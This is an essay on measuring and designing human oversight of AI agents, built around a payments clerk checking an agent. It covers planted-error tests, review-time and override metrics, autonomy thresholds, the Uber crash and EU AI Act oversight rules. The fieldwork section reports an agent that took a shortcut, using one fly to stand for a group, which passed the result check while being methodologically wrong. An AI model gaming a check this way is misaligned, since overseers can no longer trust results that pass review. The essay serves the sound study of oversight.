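Automated checks need the same two measures, how many bad outputs they catch and how many good ones they reject. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five AI models review restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the user's requirements. On average, the models caught at least 99% of the bad recommendations, no matter how detailed the accompanying account of how the recommendation had been checked. But as that account grew longer, one model went from rejecting 58% of the good recommendations to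 rejecting 96%. That model would have looked nearly perfect on a test that counted only catches. Two of the five models barely changed.

Chen and colleagues also recorded why models rejected bad recommendations, and in 98% of those rejections the model named the requirement that the recommendation broke. The payments firm should record clerks' reasons too, because a clerk may stop a duplicate payment only because the amount looks high, without noticing that it is a duplicate.

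### Planted errors

Airports have used planted errors for at least two decades. In *threat image projection*, software adds the image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. When a screener presses the button to report a suspected item, the software immediately shows whether it added the image. If it did, the screener examines the bag again with the image removed. Otherwise, staff inspect the bag further. The idea is older than airport screening, and Schwaninger and Wales trace it to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspection.

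To test whether these scores are meaningful, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), analysed 1,199,838 planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. With about 100 images per screener, the scores reached a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation between screeners' scores reflected real differences and the rest was chance. The scores also predicted performance in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. An earlier study they cite found a modest correlation with covert tests in one dataset and none in another, so the evidence for planted images is good but not overwhelming.

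The payments firm could plant five errors a week among the clerk's 250 checks, or 40 in eight weeks. If the clerk catches 24 of the 40, the catch rate is 60%, with a 95% interval from about 45% to 74%. Even the bottom of that range is well above the 25% at which checking an average payment pays for itself. A test of this size can reveal a large failure of supervision, but it is too small to show whether the clerk's new routine has raised the catch rate by the three and a half points that would cover its cost. Detecting a difference that small would take roughly 3,000 planted errors before the change and 3,000 after, or about 23 years at five a week.

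The software can plant an error by temporarily replacing a real payment with a copy that has one wrong detail. It must make the copy impossible to release, and the clerk must check the real payment afterwards. When the clerk stops a copy, the software should immediately say that the error was planted, before the clerk phones the supplier about an account that doesn't exist. The software must also exclude planted errors from the agent's error rate and from the data used for the risk score.

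The firm shouldn't ask the agent to make the mistakes. When Peh and colleagues told an AI model to state a falsehood about a candidate's materials, it refused all five times and sometimes explained why, which revealed the test. They now use ordinary software to insert errors after the model finishes its draft.

### Realism, deception and gaming

People can learn to spot planted errors instead of real ones. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners rated planted images for visual flaws. According to Buser and colleagues, they judged about a third of the images unrealistic. A clerk checking invoices might notice that every planted one has a round amount.

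Copies of real past errors look more natural, but the error log contains only errors that somebody found, so a test built from the log alone will be too easy and will overstate the catch rate. The firm should add errors that its safety analysis identified but nobody has yet caught, such as an instalment paid after a contract ended. Easy tests also make it hard to compare people. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) found that scores for cabin baggage had a reliability of 0.58 at most, possibly because nearly everyone scored high.

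Planting errors also deceives the clerk, if only about a few payments and for a few minutes. The firm can limit the deception by telling the clerk that it plants errors, why, and who sees the results, without saying when. The screeners in the study by Buser and colleagues knew about the monitoring. Knowing that errors are planted may keep a clerk more alert, which is welcome, but the measured catch rate then applies only while the planting continues.

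The EU requires extra training for screeners whose scores fall below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise staff for their scores. Once scores affect pay, a clerk gains by querying anything odd or by warning colleagues about this week's planted errors. Scores from a few dozen planted errors are also too imprecise for bonuses. Buser and colleagues cite advice that reliability should be at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9, when a result has consequences for an individual. The standard formula for lengthening a test implies about 170 planted images for 0.8 and 390 for 0.9. If the airport's figures carried over to payments, a clerk who saw five planted errors a week would need about eight months to reach 0.8 and a year and a half to reach 0.9. A very poor result is clear much sooner. If a clerk catches only 5 of 40 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate has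 an upper limit of about 26%, and the firm should find out straight away why they are missing so many.

A clerk could also pass the test by pasting the invoice and the payment into a chatbot, and the score would then measure the chatbot's skill instead of the clerk's. In trials by Peh and colleagues, who are developing a commercial test of AI skills, an AI model corrected every error in a draft when it also had the source. If a chatbot is that good at finding the firm's errors, the firm should run it on every payment and give the clerk other work.

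### Review times and override rates

Planted errors accumulate slowly, and the clerk's review times can reveal some poor checking sooner. Someone who approves 30 payments in a minute has not compared 30 invoices with the supplier file. But a long review may include a phone call or a lunch break, and the developer who skimmed a plan and then read the code line by line would have looked careless if judged by the time spent on the plan. A speed target is worse than no measure. Peh and colleagues point out that a person who sends an AI's output unread is always the fastest, so they record time but leave it out of the score.

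The override rate, the share of the agent's work that a reviewer stops or changes, has the same flaw as the approval rate. Ana overrides 6.1% of payments when the agent gets 2% wrong. If the agent improved to getting 0.5% wrong, she would still override 5.3%, because most of her overrides are needless queries. If she became as reluctant to override as Ben while the agent stayed the same, her rate would fall to 1.6%. So a sharp fall in overrides is a better sign of a change in the reviewer than of an improvement in the agent. Such a fall is a reason to plant more errors for a few weeks, but it isn't enough to identify what went wrong.

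### Trust measured by reliance

Researchers often have the same difficulty. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) object that studies distinguish calibrated trust from appropriate reliance but measure both in largely the same way, for example by counting how often people follow an AI's advice. By that measure, a clerk who approves Friday's batch because it is late would be counted as trusting the agent completely. To measure trust, a firm should ask the clerk how many of the next 100 payments will be wrong, then compare the answer with the error rate in the random sample.

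Benk and Sokol also argue that calibration presupposes a known correct answer. Questions about duplicates and account numbers have one, but reasonable people disagree about whether to pay a struggling supplier early, so no error can be planted in that decision.

An experiment can still show whether the person or the agent is making such decisions. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts did a realistic statistical analysis with a coding agent. The researchers chose at random which option the agent would favour, and the analysts went with that option 86% of the time. If the agent had no influence, they would have matched a random choice about half the time at most. The option the agent favoured therefore largely determined what the analysts chose, though they did not necessarily choose badly, since more than one answer could be reasonable.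 The payments firm could randomise which of two acceptable payment dates the agent recommends and see how often the clerk agrees.

### How experienced users supervise a coding agent

The best-known data on how supervision changes with experience come from Anthropic's February 2026 study of its coding agent. New users used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions behind them. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% to around 9% of turns, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent. These data have the limits of any behavioural measure.

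The agent also stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35%), and 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. Anthropic warns that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

Data from Anthropic's staff are consistent with the company's interpretation that experienced users have changed how they supervise the agent, and may have a better sense of when to step in. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled while interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, so staff may have been right to give it some of the extra freedom.

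The same figures could also reflect growing complacency. Experienced users have given up many of their chances to refuse an action, yet they interrupt only 9% of turns. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarised the result as users granting more freedom without intervening much more often. Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of AI systems itself weakens the abilities needed for oversight. If so, experience would make people worse supervisors.

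Interruptions are also an imprecise measure of monitoring. Users supplied missing technical context or corrections in only 32% of them. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some because the user already had enough help. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and that the product's default settings push beginners towards approving each action. The users with 750 sessions had signed up within the previous five months, so they were using the agent several times a day and may have been unusual from the start.

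Suppose that 100 of 1,000 turns contain a serious error. A user who interrupts 90 turns could be stopping 80 of the errors, or only the nine they would hit by interrupting at random. The study can't distinguish these cases, but other data could:

| Measurement | If experienced users monitor skilfully | If they have become complacent |
|---|---|---|
| Planted harmful actions in tasks of equal difficulty | They stop at least as large a share as new users | They stop a smaller share |
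| Timing of interruptions | Mostly in turns with an error, before it does damage | Spread across turns, or after the damage |
| Independent checks of turns nobody interrupted | No more errors than among new users | More errors |
| The same users followed over time | Catch rate holds or rises | Catch rate falls |

Both could be true of different people, or of the same person at different times of day.

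The answer matters because Anthropic uses the study to argue against rules that require people to approve every action. It says regulators should instead ask whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene effectively. This advice is sensible given how poorly people judge approval prompts, but regulators also need a way to test whether people are in that position. Otherwise, a lenient inspector could pass a system because it has a stop button and a live view of the agent's work, even if users catch few of the agent's mistakes.

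### Widening the agent's autonomy

The payments firm will want to give the agent more autonomy as it proves reliable. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose an agent's autonomy deliberately instead of treating it as an inevitable result of greater capability. *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (Osmani, 2026) suggests asking how much autonomy each task should have and what verification justifies it. For the firm, this means setting the agent's autonomy separately for each type of payment, using results that someone has verified.

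A clean record justifies less than people expect. If a sample of *n* payments contains no errors, the highest error rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is:

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 ÷ *n*

If 150 fully verified payments contain no errors, the upper limit on the agent's error rate is about 2%, which is its current rate. An agent that gets 2% of payments wrong has about a 5% chance of producing 150 correct ones in a row. Peh and colleagues, who screen each test question with five runs, note that the limit for five error-free runs is 45%.

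A check on an average payment stops paying for itself when the error rate is below 0.83%. To show with the same confidence that a type of payment is below that rate, the firm needs about 360 payments, all correct. "Fully verified" here means compared with the order, the delivery record and the supplier's own statement. If the evidence comes only from a clerk who catches 60% of errors, the firm needs about 600 checks without an error. The results might look like this:

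| Type of payment | Fully verified | Errors | Highest plausible error rate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic invoice, known account | 400 | 0 | 0.7% | Agent releases after the one-day hold; random sample continues |
| Foreign invoice, known account | 150 | 0 | 2% | Keep checking |
| Invoice without an order | 150 | 4 | About 6% | Agent prepares the payment, a person releases it |

The firm has to fix the sample size in advance, because if it keeps checking until it sees a run of correct payments, it will eventually find one even if the agent is still unreliable. The sample also needs to include varied payments. If 300 of the 400 went to one supplier with one invoice layout, they are weak evidence of how the agent handles other suppliers. However many payments the agent gets right, it should still need a person's approval to change a supplier's bank account, since a single mistake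 could misdirect every later payment to that supplier.

### Narrowing it faster

The firm should narrow the agent's freedom on much weaker evidence than it needs to widen it. This advice is based on a comparison of costs, not on experiments. Each week's 800 low-risk payments normally contain five errors, and the clerk checks a random 50 of the payments. Suppose the firm narrows the agent's freedom whenever these checks find two errors in four weeks. If errors rose to 20 a week, they would cost the firm an extra 6,000 dollars a week, and the rule would catch the rise within four weeks about 80% of the time. The rule would also raise a false alarm in about one four-week period in six. Each false alarm would cost 1,200 dollars if it led to 600 extra checks.

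If an agent makes a single error that could have caused a large loss, the firm should immediately narrow the agent's freedom for that type of payment, even if luck prevented the loss. It should look for the cause afterwards.

The firm can narrow the agent's authority by lengthening the hold, lowering the amount the agent may release, or having it prepare the affected payments without sending them. The clerk can then use the extra checks on a larger random sample. The firm shouldn't send all 800 payments to the clerk, who would tire and miss more errors everywhere.

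The same rule should apply to the supervisor. If the clerk's catch rate on planted errors falls sharply, any freedom the agent was given because the clerk was checking its work is no longer justified, even though the agent's record hasn't changed.

### Retesting after an update

The firm should start a new record when it adopts a new version of the agent's model. It can run the new version on past payments first, then give it narrower permissions until it has enough verified payments of each type. Smaller changes can matter as well. In one task that Peh and colleagues tested, a model left in a fault in nine runs out of ten, though a careful person would have removed it. When they added six facts to the materials that didn't change what a person had to do, the rate fell to four in ten. So the firm should also retest the agent after rewriting its instructions or after a large supplier redesigns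 its invoices.

The clerk needs retesting too, with different planted errors. If the new version reads foreign invoices correctly but sometimes pays an instalment twice, the clerk's score on misread invoices is a poor guide to how many double payments they will catch.

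## Giving supervisors time, authority and fair responsibility

A clerk can catch planted errors and still let real ones through if stopping a payment gets the clerk into trouble. The payments firm could also undo the benefits of a clear screen and a good escalation path by setting a target for payments processed per hour.

### How a firm can punish careful checking

Under a throughput target, the most useful checks hurt the clerk's record the most. Phoning a supplier about a new bank account takes about 20 minutes, long enough to check nearly seven invoices. The call might save the firm 4,000 dollars, but it appears on the clerk's record only as missed invoice checks.

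The harm from stopping a payment is also easier to see than the benefit. The supplier complains about the delay if the payment was correct, and the manager hears about it, but nobody complains if the payment was wrong, and the accounts don't show the money the firm would have lost.

Suppose the clerk's 250 weekly checks include about 15 wrong payments, and delaying a correct one costs 20 dollars. The clerk could query payments as readily as Ana, who stopped 60% of wrong payments and 5% of correct ones, or as reluctantly as Ben, who stopped 30% and 1%:

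| | Queries readily | Queries reluctantly |
|---|---|---|
| Correct payments delayed a week | 12 | 2 |
| Cost of those delays (dollars) | 235 | 47 |
| Wrong payments stopped a week | 9.2 | 4.6 |
| Loss prevented (dollars) | 3,670 | 1,840 |

Reluctance saves the firm 188 dollars a week in delays and costs it about 1,830 in errors. A manager who sees only the delays will prefer the reluctant clerk, which starts a reinforcing loop:

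1. The clerk stops some payments, and the correct ones go out late.
2. The manager criticises the delays, and nobody records the losses that the clerk prevented.
3. The clerk stops fewer payments.
4. Complaints fall, so the manager decides that the agent needs less checking and raises the hourly target.
5. The clerk has less time for each payment and stops even fewer.

Losses should eventually counteract this, but many duplicates are silent errors, and it is hard to trace a loss discovered months later to one hurried check. (The loop is an argument from incentives, not an experimental result.)

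The firm can weaken the loop by recording what the clerk prevents. Its error log already gives the possible loss from each error, so it can print the weekly total beside the cost of delays. The clerk should see that total too. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that supervisors are more likely to want to supervise well when the work is motivating and satisfying.

Paperwork can also discourage people from stopping a system. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, suggest that people may not override a system if they have to file a report each time and doubt they can justify the decision. The firm could ask for the same short note whether the clerk approves a payment or stops it.

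Some reviewers gain directly from approval. Sterz and colleagues describe an HR manager who must invite the best candidates to interview and also correct unfairness in the AI system that ranks them. The two duties conflict if correcting the unfairness means inviting people who look less suitable. In the payments firm, the buyer who ordered the packaging wants the supplier paid quickly, and the manager who chose the agent wants few overrides. The clerk should report to someone with neither interest. The buyer can still supply facts about the order, but shouldn't decide whether to release the payment.

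### Conditions for effective supervision

Sterz and colleagues argue that a supervisor is effective only with all of the following:

- *Causal power* is the ability to change what the system does or what results from it. A stop button that doesn't work gives no causal power.
- *Epistemic access* is knowing enough to recognise a risk and what would reduce it.
- *Self-control* is the ability to choose an action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive.
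- *Fitting intentions* means wanting to reduce the risk, while giving due weight to other people's interests.

Sterz and colleagues argue that people are morally responsible for reducing a risk when they have the power to affect the outcome, access to the relevant information, and self-control. How much of each a supervisor needs depends on the situation, but on this view, a firm that withholds any of them can't fairly blame the supervisor for the result. Sterz and colleagues caution that legal responsibility may follow different rules.

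In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) list four components of effective oversight for AI agents: knowledge of what the system can and can't do, observation of its actions, control over its behaviour, and timely intervention when it fails. Intervention depends on the other components, since someone with a pause button still needs to know when to press it. In the agents they observed, developers mostly provided ways to intervene and neglected knowledge and observation. Passi and Singh think this is partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done.

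Their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory includes a case in which an agent's error did not show in its final output. The laboratory was testing agents on ordinary research tasks, including a comparison of how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. The agent should have averaged the speeds for each fly and then averaged across the flies, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the result fell within the permitted margin and passed. The team discovered the shortcut only when it reviewed how the agent had worked, and judged the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

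The researchers knew how to do the analysis, could see the agent's steps, and had time to check them because testing agents was their job. If their laboratory had rewarded them for the number of analyses they finished, they would have had a reason to accept the file. The case doesn't show how often agents take such shortcuts, but the next group of flies might not have included one so close to the average.

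The two lists overlap, but only Sterz and colleagues make attention and motives separate conditions:

| Sterz and colleagues | Closest match in Passi and Singh | What the payments clerk needs |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic access | Knowledge and observation | The invoice, the supplier file, the action log and a list of the agent's usual errors |
| Causal power | Control and timely intervention | Permission to stop a payment, and a hold long enough to use it |
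| Self-control | None | A workload that allows attention and rest |
| Fitting intentions | None | No bonus or manager that favours approval |

Passi and Singh address some of the remaining gaps by giving duties to the organisation that deploys the agent. They say it should provide time, training and staff for oversight, and specify who can halt the agent, revoke its access or make it redo the work. They want organisations to treat oversight as part of the job, not as an informal addition to a full workload.

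At the payments firm, the 250 checks take 12.5 hours a week, ten calls about new accounts take more than three, and the practice, breaks and handovers take over five. Together they take about 21 hours, more than half of a full-time job. If the firm gives this work to a clerk whose week is already full, much of it won't get done.

The clerk also needs authority over the agent itself. Mateescu argues in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* that people must be able to suspend, change or revoke the authority they delegate. A clerk who can stop individual payments but can't suspend the agent would be unable to respond adequately to a corrupt supplier file.

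### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Madeleine Clare Elish uses *moral crumple zone* for a person who absorbs the blame for an automated system's failure despite having little power to prevent it. Passi and Singh warn that users of AI agents can end up in this position. In the payments firm, the log might show "approved by clerk" beside a fraudulent payment that the clerk had only ten seconds to examine.

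People who are given responsibility but no real choice may not feel responsible. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), people overseeing a drone that crashed felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash if they had no meaningful choice. Naming a powerless supervisor may therefore give a firm someone to blame without making supervision much more careful.

### The 2018 Uber crash

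On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test an automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to monitor the system and take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds:

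| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | The operator looks down towards her phone, which is streaming a television show |
| 5.6 seconds | The system detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle |
| 1.2 seconds | The system determines that a collision is imminent, but its design delays braking for one second in case of a false alarm |
| About 1 second | The operator looks up |
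| 0.02 seconds | The operator begins to steer away |

The system never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict her path. Its designers had also ruled out emergency braking that would make a crash less severe but not prevent it, and relied on the operator instead.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start reacting, and could probably have avoided the crash or reduced the impact. It gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. She doesn't fully fit Elish's description, because she probably could have prevented the death.

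But the NTSB also found that Uber had contributed to the crash by assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators ineffectively and doing too little to prevent automation complacency. About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one, which allowed it to run more cars. The remaining operator also had to record unusual events on a tablet, which meant looking away from the road.

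Uber had also set Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its braking prevented a collision in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

Uber filmed its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule, retrained nine and dismissed nine. It kept records only of checks that found a violation, so it couldn't tell how common phone use was. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode and received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

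The NTSB called the operator's long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". That is plausible, but streaming a show throughout the trip was also a deliberate breach of the rules, as the NTSB recognised. Either way, Uber should have expected some operators to look away, and it already had the cameras to check whether they did.

After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in each car and kept Volvo's automatic braking on. It installed a camera system that sounds a chime and alerts a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. It also moved safety and training into a department independent of the development team, and let any employee request a halt to testing over a safety concern.

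The NTSB doesn't assign blame or legal liability. Sterz and colleagues hold that several people can be responsible for the same risk, so the operator's fault doesn't excuse the company. If a firm dismissed the clerk after a fraudulent payment and changed nothing else, the next clerk would work under the same conditions.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets rules for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Sterz and colleagues examined the version that the European Parliament approved in 2024. Under Article 14, providers have to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively and prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

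- understand the system's capabilities and limits, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

Knowing about automation bias is a weak safeguard, since even training doesn't prevent it. Having the clerk record a decision before seeing the agent's summary would probably reduce the bias more than a warning on a training slide, though the warning might satisfy an inspector.

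Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A deployer should therefore be able to show who supervises the system, what training they have had, what they may stop without asking, and how many hours they have for the work. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, but neither article sets a minimum catch rate. Sterz and colleagues expect courts to have to decide what counts as effective, so results from tests with planted errors would be useful evidence.

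These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms the new dates:

| High-risk systems | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
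| AI in regulated products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

If a system was on the market before the date the rules start to apply to it, they generally cover it only if its design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Separately, all deployers must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level of it.

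An agent that pays suppliers probably isn't high-risk, so the payments firm may never have to meet Articles 14 and 26. Their requirements are still a reasonable minimum for the clerk's job.

### The case against oversight rules

Sterz and colleagues report that critics of oversight rules, notably Green, doubt that people can supervise AI systems well enough for the rules to work. Green, who analysed 41 policy documents, also objects in a 2022 paper that such rules can legitimise flawed systems. Critics also find it ironic that organisations often adopt AI to overcome human errors and then rely on the same people to correct the AI.

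Low catch rates support this objection. A company whose reviewers stop 5% of harmful decisions could still show an inspector the reviewers' names, training certificates and stop button, and tell a rejected job applicant that a person had reviewed the decision. Green wants evidence that people can oversee a system before any rule relies on them to do it.

Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed, and that it would be a mistake to dismiss oversight before defining what makes it effective. People have caught automated systems' errors in some settings, and in some tasks they decide more accurately when software uses conformal prediction to narrow their options. Another, practical reason to keep the rules is that they give reviewers a legal basis for demanding training, authority and support.

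The disagreement depends largely on what counts as compliance. Green's objection is strong if a company only has to put a person in the process. But if the company has to show that this person catches errors under ordinary working conditions, the rule could expose a flawed system instead of excusing it. If nobody can catch enough of the errors, the company should restrict the system or stop using it, because adding a reviewer would only give the company someone to blame.

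### Can this supervisor see, understand, stop and afford to stop?

The payments firm can test the clerk's job with four questions:

| Question | Good evidence | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Can the clerk see what the agent is doing? | The clerk opens the invoice, supplier file and log before the money leaves | The clerk sees only the agent's report |
| Can the clerk understand it? | The clerk catches planted errors and gives the right reason | The clerk accepts "account verified" when the log shows no comparison |
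| Can the clerk stop it? | In a drill, the clerk suspends the agent without asking anyone | The clerk needs permission from a manager who is often away |
| Can the clerk afford to stop it? | Clerks who delayed correct payments in good faith suffered no penalty | Queries fall whenever a processing target is due |

The firm should answer these questions by looking at ordinary working days rather than the job description. On paper, Uber's operator could see the road, had trained on the system and could brake at any time, but the company rarely checked whether its operators were watching the road. If the answer to any question is no, the firm should change the job or give the agent less freedom. Until then, it shouldn't log the clerk's click as a check.
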